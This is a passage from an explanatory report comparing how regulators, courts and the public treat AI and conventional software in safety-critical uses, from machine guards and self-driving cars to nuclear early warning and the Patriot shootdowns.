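In the other version, a network examines camera pictures and gives each one a score for the presence of a person. The arm stops if the score is above a threshold *z*. Braband and Schäbe analyse a simple classifier of this form. Assume that the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for an empty floor and on 6 when someone is there. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, then

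*chance of missing a person in a picture = Φ(z − 6)*

*chance of a false stop in a picture = 1 − Φ(z)*

With *z* = 3, the network misses a person in one picture out of 740 and causes false stops at the same rate when the floor is empty. With *z* = 2, it misses a person in only one picture out of about 32,000, but one picture of an empty floor in 44 causes a false stop. At ten pictures a second, that would be a false stop every four or five seconds if the errors were independent. Even with *z* = 3, there would be one about every 74 seconds, so a real design would have to combine several pictures.

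The figure of one in 32,000 is also suspect. Adler and Klaes report that models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in a thousand and one in ten cases. A much lower error rate would depend on the bell curve holding where the engineers have hardly any data.

The table compares the approvals for the hand-written guard, a network that its maker has frozen, and a network that keeps learning. The entries for the two networks are inferences from the rules, since no official guidance covers this guard.

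| Requirement | Hand-written code | Frozen network | Network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| Software evidence under IEC 61508 | Prescribed design, review and testing | No complete set of methods yet, so the developer has to persuade the assessor | As for the frozen network, but learning makes the tests out of date |
| Machinery Regulation | Maker may certify it by following official standards | Disputed, but probably an outside body | Always an outside body |
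| AI Act, high-risk duties | None | Probably, from August 2028 | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Product liability | Full | Full | Full, and the court considers the learning |

An outside body will probably have to certify the frozen network, however "self-evolving" is defined. A maker can certify its own guard only if official standards cover all the relevant requirements, and those standards were written for conventional programs. The AI Act entries follow the Act's 2024 text. EU institutions have since debated regulating AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, so the maker may not face two full sets of duties in 2028.

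Adler and Klaes would replace fixed lists of measures with a safety case for each guard. The maker would have to state the assumptions behind each safety case, even mundane ones. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the safety case depends on their clothes letting enough heat through, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear.

The factory could also avoid most of these approvals by using both versions. The scanner would remain the safety function, and the network would only slow the arm when someone was still five metres away, so that the scanner had to stop it less often. If the network failed, the scanner would still stop the arm at two metres. Conventional software would thus protect people from equipment that AI controls, as in the ISO and IEC report. However, the scanner can only stop the arm, whereas a trained system might steer it around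 the worker.

### Whether the standards separate AI too sharply

Nolte and colleagues argue that current standards and research separate the safety problems of AI too strictly from those of other software. In their view, many of the problems blamed on AI come from the open world a system works in. They imagine a pedestrian stepping out from behind a row of parked vehicles as an automated car passes. If the designers never considered that parked vehicles can hide people, the car is dangerous whether a neural network or hand-written code is driving it.

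The remedy also starts the same way for both. The designers add hidden areas to the specification and require the car to slow down near them. The work differs only after that, because a network also needs training pictures with the hidden areas labelled. Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend one analysis of the car's behaviour, independent of the technology, followed by separate checks for each type of component.

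Some hazards arise whether or not a system uses AI. A worker crouching behind a pallet may be hidden from both a machine guard's laser scanner and a camera. Rules that required checks for hidden workers only when the guard used AI would overlook the same hazard in other guards. Much of the history of conventional software also shows this overlap. For example, the designers of MCAS, the flight-control function in the Boeing 737 MAX, misjudged how pilots would respond to it, although it did not use AI.

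But a network may not follow even a good specification. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) identify two causes of the gap between what people want from an AI and what they get. One is the complexity of the environment in which the AI operates, a problem that conventional software also faces. The other is that training sets the parameters, so developers don't choose them directly and don't understand them well enough to predict every result. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that AI needs assurance methods beyond those in each industry's existing standards.

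Schnitzer and colleagues' method, which they illustrate with a driverless regional train, starts from a list of known weaknesses in AI, such as inaccurate labels or poor performance in fog. Engineers turn each weakness into a requirement that they can check with a yes or no. But no one can prove that the list is complete, and Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a threshold for one component may give false confidence about the whole train.

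Nolte and colleagues accept that opacity, sensitivity to small changes in the input and the quality of training data are specific to AI, so they disagree with Schnitzer and colleagues mainly about where separate treatment should begin. Their pedestrian case is hypothetical, and they call for more research on how to connect the two levels. Until someone can show how a network's error rate affects the risk to a pedestrian, regulators have good reason to ask for extra evidence about the network, but the car's use of AI gives them no comparable reason to analyse the street more carefully.

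### Clinical software and frontier AI in the United States

American law applies the same test to clinical decision software with or without AI. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts a program from regulation as a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information, supports a health professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. A program that analyses scans is therefore not exempt, whether it is conventional software or a neural network.

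The last condition is harder for machine learning to meet. MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice, but a neural network's developer has to find another way to show a doctor the basis for a recommendation. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plain description of how the program works, the data behind it and its validation results. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy on programs that offer a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The change applies to both conventional programs and AI.

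The FDA has made some updates to AI in medical devices easier. A 2022 law lets makers of medical devices get planned changes approved in advance. The law also covers devices without AI, but the FDA's 2024 guidance on such plans gives detailed instructions specifically for AI. The maker of a program that reads scans could describe how it will retrain the model and what tests each new version must pass, then release versions within those limits without a new application. The U.S. Air Force, by contrast, would require a new certification for each retrained model in a nuclear weapon system.

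State laws on frontier AI have no close counterpart for conventional software. The main duties in California's 2025 law apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law does not require them to use outside assessors. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

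New York's RAISE Act also relies heavily on published safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under these laws, a frontier developer has to do more than a company that sells operating systems, but far less than aviation rules require of a company that sells flight-control software, which must be approved before anyone flies with it.

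On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside audit would go further than California's law, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could skip the audit without breaking the law.

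The table compares what each rule asks of AI with what it asks of other software for the same function.

| Rule | Demand on AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, fault correction | More | AI is not recommended from SIL 2 upwards |
| IEC 61508, other safety functions | Same wording, harder to meet | The methods assume conventional programming |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | Same for class I, more for class II | Class II must also meet TS 22440 |
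| ISO/PAS 8800 for cars | More | Requirements for training data and lifelong monitoring |
| European aviation concept paper | More | Extra evidence on training, and a frozen model |
| EU AI Act | More | High-risk duties, postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | More if self-evolving | The maker cannot certify its own product |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nearly the same | Courts also consider learning after sale |
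| US exemption for clinical software | Same wording, harder to meet | Doctors must be able to review the basis of the advice |
| FDA plans for future changes | Same law, clearer route for AI | Detailed guidance on retraining without a new application |
| California and New York laws | More | No equivalent duties for other general-purpose software |
| White House accord | More, but voluntary | An external auditor, with no legal penalty for refusing one |

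## Human control over automated decisions

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and several governments have promised that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American senators and a computer manager in California demanded much the same of conventional software in the 1980s, although such promises are now usually presented as a response to AI. By then nobody could keep computers out of nuclear decisions altogether, so the dispute was about what people would still do. The computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) wrote that short warning times made computers necessary for analysing data and controlling communications.

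### Approving, vetoing and rubber-stamping

A human "in the loop" approves each action before a machine takes it, while a human "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts unless someone vetoes the action. A third arrangement looks the same as informed approval on an organisation chart, but the person who formally approves each action sees only the machine's recommendation.

An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a computer recommends firing at an approaching object, and the operator fails to react in time in 20 percent of cases. When the operator does react and can see the sensor data, he or she rejects 90 percent of the false recommendations and accepts 95 percent of the correct ones. An operator who reacts but sees only the recommendation accepts 90 percent of both the false and the correct ones.

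| Arrangement | False recommendations that lead to firing | Real threats the system lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves and sees the sensor data | 8% | 24% |
| Operator can veto and sees the sensor data | 28% | 4% |
| Operator approves and sees only the recommendation | 72% | 28% |

A system that fires unless a person vetoes it will fire by mistake more often than one that needs approval, but it will miss few real threats. That may suit a ship under attack from fast missiles, because its crew could die if they hesitated, but it would suit a nuclear force very badly.

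The operator who sees only the recommendation does worse than the first operator on both counts. This operator accepts true and false recommendations at the same rate, so an approved action is no more likely to be justified than the recommendation was. In the earlier example, about one attack warning in a thousand was real. If a leader had no other information, only about one approved launch in a thousand would respond to a real attack. A more reluctant leader would launch less often, but the same proportion of launches would be mistaken.

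People may also neglect other evidence when they have it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's conclusions too readily, or to overlook what the computer does not mention. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students, rather than trained officers, who monitored instruments in a simulated flying task. The students had been told, correctly, that the instruments were accurate. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one.

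### A recommendation to the president

Lin imagines the third arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. AI would process the satellite and radar data and give the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no people involved before that point. The leader would still decide, so the country could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop. But the leader would have no other information about the attack and would probably defer to the machine because of automation bias.

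Presidents may never have studied radar tracks themselves, but in 1979 and 1980 officers stopped the false alarms before anyone called the president. Lin's chain removes those officers, so the president would be the first person to question the warning and would have the least time to do it.

A president would know whether relations with the other country were calm, and might ask, as Petrov did, why an enemy would attack with so few missiles. But in a crisis, knowing that relations were tense would make a false warning more believable.

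People further down the chain of command could not make up for this. Lin points out that in every known arrangement, a launch order passes through several people before it reaches the weapons. Their job is to make sure that a genuine order arrives and that nobody launches without one. If a president gave a genuine order because of a false warning, their checks would confirm the order.

### The Senate hearing of April 1984

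Senators objected to automating decisions in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, when the Foreign Relations Committee questioned officials about it. The plan included lasers to destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, a phase that lasts only a few minutes. The officials acknowledged that this might leave the White House no time to decide, and that a computer might have to decide instead.

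Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, for president, since he would at least be on line all the time. He asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, replied that he certainly had not. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a mistaken use of the defence provoked a real Soviet attack. He then suggested that the president might make a mistake, and Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's research agency, answered that technology might make that impossible. Biden told Cooper he had just convinced him that Cooper should not run the programme.

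The senators' objection applied equally to software without AI, since a short program of hand-written rules would have taken the decision away from the president just as completely. The officials also had a reasonable point, because a mistaken laser shot at empty sky would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. Biden asked whether the Soviet Union would see it that way.

According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if the leadership died, but rejected it. They instead built Perimeter, which left the last step to a few duty officers in a bunker.

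### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning. His complaint defined this as any procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) sets out the arguments from the hearing of his appeal on 10 July 1985 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

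Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that launch on warning was unconstitutional for two reasons. The first was that only Congress can declare war, and a launch on warning would start a nuclear war before Congress could act. The second was that the policy handed the president's own power to wage war to a computer, which took away his discretion. Congress could have fixed the first problem by approving the policy, but Brisson told the judges that it could not fix the second.

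The claims covered only retaliatory missiles in peacetime, so they would not have applied to the missile defences that had alarmed the senators. Johnson asked the court to declare the policy unconstitutional but had not yet asked it to order anyone to stop following it.

Brisson overstated part of her evidence. She claimed that American sensors received thousands of false alerts a year, citing the 3,703 routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater had counted, but none of those conferences concerned a reading that looked threatening.

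One judge drew out a more interesting version of her argument. He suggested that if a computer could start a war without any further human decision, then installing it was itself a decision to fight, and the president had made that decision without Congress. On this view people do decide, but months or years in advance, without knowing the circumstances. The judge's point was that a war needs a decision by someone who knows what is happening.

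John Penrose, arguing for the government, told the judges that the issue was whether the matter belonged in court, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. He argued that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, and that judges had no workable standard for deciding the case. He also warned that a missile from a submarine near Washington might soon be able to reach the city in 90 seconds. He argued that Johnson's theory would forbid any system that could respond to such an attack, even if having one helped to deter it.

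Penrose conceded that in a suitable case a court could decide whether a president was waging war without Congress. The judges also challenged his claim that Congress had approved the policy by funding it.

The district judge dismissed Johnson's suit in 1984 because it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for different reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). It said that there was no evidence the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. A Californian's challenge to the implementation of launch on warning came before the same court again in 1988. Judge Beezer wrote the opinion, which did not rule against the policy either.

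Records that were secret at the time make the lack of evidence look less conclusive. In his 1981 directive, Reagan told the military not to rely on an irrevocable launch, but he also included launch on warning in the criteria for nuclear war planning, according to the National Security Archive. Odom had already written a critique of launch on warning. Johnson could not have used either document, and the directive would only partly have helped him.

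Because both courts dismissed the case at the outset, neither examined whether a computer would have made the decision. Hart and Goldwater had reported in 1980 that only trained people could direct any response to a warning. Johnson's claim is more convincing if it is about the third arrangement, which did not require AI and in which a president has a few minutes to give his approval based on a machine's conclusion.

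### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence crews have long worked with much less control than anyone has proposed for nuclear weapons. The Patriot, whose clock error contributed to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991, can select and fire at targets automatically while its crew supervises. In the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

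The battery's crew approved the shot at the Tornado. They had the authority to refuse, but hardly any information that would have given them a reason to. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, using generic criteria that did not reflect the missiles Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. The battery was missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what the object was. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

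The second case was closer to a failed veto. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and its missiles hit the Navy aircraft.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army trained crews to trust the software. The Board thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots also engaged two allied aircraft, so nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

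John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, thought more human involvement would not be enough. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds when it is wrong. He thought crews needed enough expertise to judge the system's decisions, which takes much more training than learning to operate it.

People with full control also make terrible mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew had the correct information on their screens but misread it under stress. Human approval removes some errors and adds others, so its value depends on whether people have time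 and a second source of information.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version is probably still in force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Because this definition is based on what the weapon does, it can cover weapons that run on hand-written rules from the 1980s as well as those that use neural networks.

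The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human to approve every attack, although many people believe it does. It also requires realistic testing, and new tests after software changes. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this if the military need is urgent. Since the 2023 revision, weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles for AI, so AI must meet slightly more requirements than other software.

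The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Some other weapons must follow the directive but can skip the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot, which killed three allied airmen, would usually qualify for this exemption. The department presumably exempts such defences because they have to work quickly and it has decades of experience with them.

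The directive does not cover attack-warning computers because they are not weapons. It would cover a missile that launched itself, but the nuclear surety rules would already prohibit one because they require every critical signal to trace back to a deliberate human act.

### The nuclear pledges

Between June and October 2022, three nuclear-armed countries promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Lin quotes the main commitments. The table also includes the policy that Congress put into the annual defence act in December 2024.

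| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning software? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | British nuclear weapons, through "human political control" at all times | Unclear |
| Joint paper by France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Arguably |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Arguably |
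| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Human action in carrying out a president's decision | No |

The act states that the use of AI should not compromise this principle, but it sets no penalty. A stronger bill from 2023 would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it as a separate law.

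In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution specifically on AI in nuclear command. The non-binding resolution calls for human control over nuclear decisions. More than 110 countries voted for it, while the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. Countries that opposed it may have objected to parts of the text other than human control. Russia has not published a pledge as specific as the American one.

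It is hard to tell what these commitments have changed in practice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help his command process information but would never make its decisions. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI in nuclear command, and that no one had seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's warning of September 2026 added little direct evidence.

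### What the pledges leave out

Critics object that a promise about the final decision does not restrict the software used to reach it. This is true of the statement by Biden and Xi. An AI could detect an attack, judge the enemy's intentions and draw up the options, and both governments would still have kept their promise as long as a president chose among them.

The objection is weaker against the American and joint statements, because assessing a warning is surely part of "informing" a decision. Lin still finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes early warning or target recommendations. A government could decide that a program was not "critical", or could satisfy the wording by having one officer pass on the AI's assessment with no way to check it. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least raise the question of what the person is supposed to do. But the Pentagon's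 "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a similar phrase, and it would still allow a Patriot missile system to operate in automatic mode.

The statement by Biden and Xi has another gap, because it contrasts human control only with control by AI. Read literally, it would permit a conventional program to launch missiles whenever two sensors agreed. Probably no one intended this, but such a program is closer to what Johnson feared than most uses of AI are.

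Some dangerous decisions are not about nuclear weapons. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might see the attack as the start of a nuclear strike. None of the pledges would have applied to the AI's decision.

Lin would judge each use of AI separately. An application is less risky if people have time to review its output, if they can compare that output with a known truth, and if the rest of the system can work without it. Choosing targets years in advance leaves time for review, but choosing them during an attack does not. A judgment about an enemy's intentions can't be compared with a known truth, however much time there is. AI could strengthen human control in some roles, for example by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable.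 A reviewer would have days to check the warning by looking at the person's file and talking to colleagues.

Other countries could not verify a pledge that spelled all this out. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines under construction, but they cannot show what a computer is doing, and Lin argues that even inspectors on site could be deceived about a program's purpose. He therefore expects little from treaties and more from self-restraint. A country that fears a rival is cheating has a strong reason to keep an AI that finds submarines, but a much weaker reason to remove the officers who check its own warnings, because if it launched by mistake it would probably suffer retaliation whether or not the rival had kept the pledge.

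## Is AI held to a stricter standard? The arguments on each side

Governments have presented their promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons mainly as a response to AI, although conventional software could also launch a missile by mistake. People who argue that AI is held to an unfairly strict standard usually point to self-driving cars, a less extreme case. Their opponents compare AI with nuclear power, aviation and weapons, and conclude that AI developers have to prove far less than the makers of those older systems did.

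### The double-standard argument

The complaint about unfair demands rests on three premises:

1. Two systems that do the same task and could cause the same harm should meet the same standard, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
2. AI has to meet a stricter standard than other systems that do the same task.
3. No relevant difference justifies this.

If all three are true, AI faces a double standard. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* argues that people demand flawless machines but accept the deaths human drivers cause as part of daily travel, and that this leads to more deaths by delaying safer cars.

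Holding AI to "the same standard" as other critical software can mean tolerating the same failure rate or requiring the same evidence. Requiring the same evidence is not always equally strict. A test that runs every line of a program reveals a lot about conventional code and almost nothing about a neural network, so a regulator who accepted it for both would be more lenient towards the network. Different evidence can therefore be fair if it gives reviewers similar confidence in both systems.

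The answer also depends on what AI is compared with. Many of the civil rules described earlier do require more of AI than of conventional software, at least on paper. Noema, however, compares machines with human drivers, and evidence about one comparison does not settle the other. Regulators were stricter with machines than with people long before machine learning. When they derived aviation's one-in-a-billion target, they allotted aircraft systems only a tenth of the overall accident rate and left the rest to other causes, such as pilots' mistakes. Holding machines to a stricter standard than people therefore does not necessarily show prejudice against AI.

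### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Several experiments have measured the gap between what people expect of self-driving cars and of human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Participants rated how acceptable they found various risks, such as one death in road crashes per 10,000 people a year. One group rated the risks for human driving, and the other for a future in which self-driving cars provided daily transport. The researchers used the ratings to calculate the risk that half of each group would accept.

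| Road deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to half the participants, self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Acceptable to half the participants, human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Actual rate | 8.5 | 18.8 |

Participants in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe as human drivers. Insurance Journal (2018), reporting on the Chinese survey, said this would eliminate 75 to 80 percent of road deaths. The researchers said safety would have to improve a hundredfold for people to broadly accept the risk, which would make cars about as safe as trains and airliners.

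But the participants also found human driving far too dangerous. The actual death rate in South Korea was more than eight times what half of them said they would accept from human drivers, and in China it was about 90 times. People in both countries travel by road anyway, so the participants' answers are a poor guide to the risks people tolerate. The interviewers recruited participants in places like parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so the samples may not represent either country.

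In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride. The students read that either a human driver or a self-driving car had the average safety record of all human drivers. They were less willing to accept the risk from the self-driving car, which the researchers attributed to lower trust rather than greater fear. Some students may not have believed the car's stated safety record.

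Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. In one, only 11 percent of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver. In another, the average participant wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, and a human ride-hailing driver to be safer than 68 percent. Participants therefore held the self-driving car to a standard 11 percentage points higher, but most of their apparently extreme demand for safety applied to human drivers too.

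One reason for such high demands is that people overrate their own driving. In the second study, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants in the third study about this common mistake. Those participants rated themselves about 12 points lower and relaxed their demands on human drivers, but did not measurably relax their demands on self-driving cars, so overconfidence does not seem to be the whole explanation. All the answers were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when they can actually take a cheap self-driving taxi.

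British respondents gave similar answers in December 2024. Lara Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a survey that asked 1,000 people about using automated cars that were less safe, as safe or safer than a "competent and careful" human driver. The survey found that 3.7 percent would use a slightly less safe car, 36.8 percent an equally safe one, 56.5 percent a slightly safer one and about three in four a much safer one. Respondents also greatly underestimated the danger of existing traffic, guessing on average that 11,402 people had been killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711.

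British law sets a lower standard than many of these respondents want. It requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that courts and others already use "careful and competent" as the benchmark for human driving. The law therefore nominally sets the same minimum for both, although many human drivers do not meet it. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public opinion for the department, report that the benchmark lacks a clear definition.

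### How people react to the same accident

People may also judge a machine more harshly than a person after an accident. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 British residents six dangerous traffic situations, each ending in a near miss, a minor accident or a major one. Half the participants read that the driver was an advanced computer with an impeccable safety record, and half read that it was an experienced person. In five of the six situations, participants blamed the computer more and trusted it less, although the events were identical.

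In the sixth situation, which involved a bus, participants blamed the human driver more. A follow-up experiment suggested that they did so because they thought a person should have seen the accident coming. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people always hold self-driving cars to a higher standard. Participants seem to have blamed each driver for failing at what they expected that driver to do well. Those expectations can be wrong, but they don't amount to demanding more of every machine.

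Opinions also depend on who bears the risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a paper on public support for AI driving, cites a 2018 finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. It also criticises researchers for asking mostly about the dangers of self-driving cars and much less about the human drivers around them.

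In a newer survey about AI in general, 94 percent of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares this with expert forecasts that put the risk from AI about 4,000 times higher, or about 600,000 deaths a year. That figure is an estimate of risk, not a count of people AI has killed. The respondents were asking AI to match a standard that an older industry already meets. Whether that is fair depends on how the AI is used, since some uses, such as recommending music, pose little risk to life.

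These experiments are evidence that people often demand more of automation than of human drivers, but not that they demand more of AI than of other software. None of the experiments included a question about a car that runs on hand-written rules, and participants may object to giving up control to any machine.

Uncertainty about crash rates is also a practical reason to ask for a safety margin. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing a small improvement would take billions of miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that self-driving cars have not yet covered enough miles to establish that they cause fewer fatal crashes than people do. Someone who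 would be content with equal safety might therefore ask for a measured record better than that of human drivers.

### Which differences are relevant

Defenders of a stricter standard for AI can point out that nobody can read the rules it follows, its inputs are open-ended, it has no single purpose, it changes often, and many copies share the same fault. Some of these differences are between AI and people, some are between AI and conventional software, and some come from the task.

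Unlike conventional software, AI follows rules that people cannot read. Nolte and colleagues point out that the largest models have trillions of interacting parameters, so engineers cannot examine their structure as they would examine an ordinary component. This justifies asking for other evidence, such as longer trials, but not requiring a lower failure rate, because a person injured by a machine is no better off if its code was readable. Readable code also helps only if someone independent reads it, so outsiders learn little from conventional code that a company keeps secret.

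Whether a system faces open-ended inputs depends on its task. Nolte and colleagues argued this with the example of a pedestrian hidden by parked vehicles, and Parnas raised the same problem for conventional missile-defence software. But engineers often choose machine learning because the inputs are too varied for written rules. AI will therefore face heavier demands on average, even if regulators ignore how it was built.

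The lack of a single purpose matters mainly for frontier AI. Spreadsheets and operating systems are general-purpose too, but someone has to build a dangerous application on top of them, whereas a frontier model may be able to do something dangerous on request. That is a good reason to give its developer duties that a spreadsheet company does not have. The lack of a single purpose matters less when a hospital uses a model only to summarise patients' records, since the hospital can test the model on that task.

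Frequent change is a weaker reason to single out AI. Retraining can alter a network's behaviour on any input, while a programmer who changes one part of a conventional program can sometimes show that the rest is unaffected. However, a network can be frozen after training, and many conventional programs receive updates every few weeks. A rule about updates would address the risk from frequent changes more directly than a rule about AI. The U.S. Air Force's ban on continuous delivery for nuclear critical software, for example, applies whether or not the software uses AI.

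Software differs from people in that every copy of a program has the same faults. Suppose 10,000 human drivers each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of crashing on any given day. On average, there will be one crash a day. If 10,000 cars instead run the same program, and a rare condition makes them all crash at once, on average once in 10,000 days, the long-run average is still one crash a day, but the crashes happen 10,000 at a time.

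Engineers distinguish these cases by separating individual risk, which Khlaaf and West explain is a single person's annual chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. The individual risk in the example is the same in both cases, but the societal risk is much greater for the cars with the shared program. A society that especially fears disasters can reasonably demand more of the program than of the drivers. But conventional software is just as easy to copy as AI (every Boeing 737 MAX had MCAS, for example), so this is no reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than conventional software.

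AI differs from people most in its shared faults. People's reasoning is also hard to inspect, as the dispute over transparency showed. The important differences between AI and conventional software are AI's unreadable rules and, for frontier models, the range of uses. The premise that there is no relevant difference is therefore false in general, but this does not justify every rule that singles out AI.

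### Swapping the AI for ordinary code

One test that can help decide which rules are fair is to imagine replacing an AI with hand-written code that makes exactly the same mistakes on the same inputs. If people would demand less of that code, they are reacting to something other than the AI's mistakes.

At first sight, EU law applies a double standard to the machine guard described earlier, whose network misses a worker in one picture out of 740. If a hand-written program missed the same workers, the guard would be just as dangerous and would still need SIL 2. But its maker would not have the AI Act's high-risk duties and might be allowed to certify the guard without an outside body.

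An assessor could object that the test assumes the two versions make the same mistakes, when the main problem is that nobody knows this before the guard enters service. The assessor can learn something about the hand-written version by reading it, but needs another source of information about the network. Extra requirements for training data and trials are compatible with equal treatment because they help the assessor find out how often the network fails.

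The objection does not cover duties that would be equally useful for a program with or without machine learning. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. After an accident involving a program that controls a gas supply, investigators will want a log whether or not the program used machine learning. Requiring logs only for AI is hard to justify, except as a first step towards requiring them for all such programs.

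The U.S. Air Force's nuclear software manual does better on this test. A neural network would probably fail its rules, but so would conventional code that checkers could not audit.

NORAD's 427M computer system displayed false attacks three times in seven months. If a neural network had that record today, a government would probably face strong pressure to switch it off. That might be because people are harder on AI than on other software, or because they are harder on all software than they were in 1980. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how people today would react to a conventional warning computer with the same record.

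Researchers could test this with cars by adding a third group to the design that Shariff and colleagues used. People in this group would read that the car follows rules written by engineers. If they asked for as much safety as the group with the ordinary self-driving car, the extra demand would be about automation and not AI.

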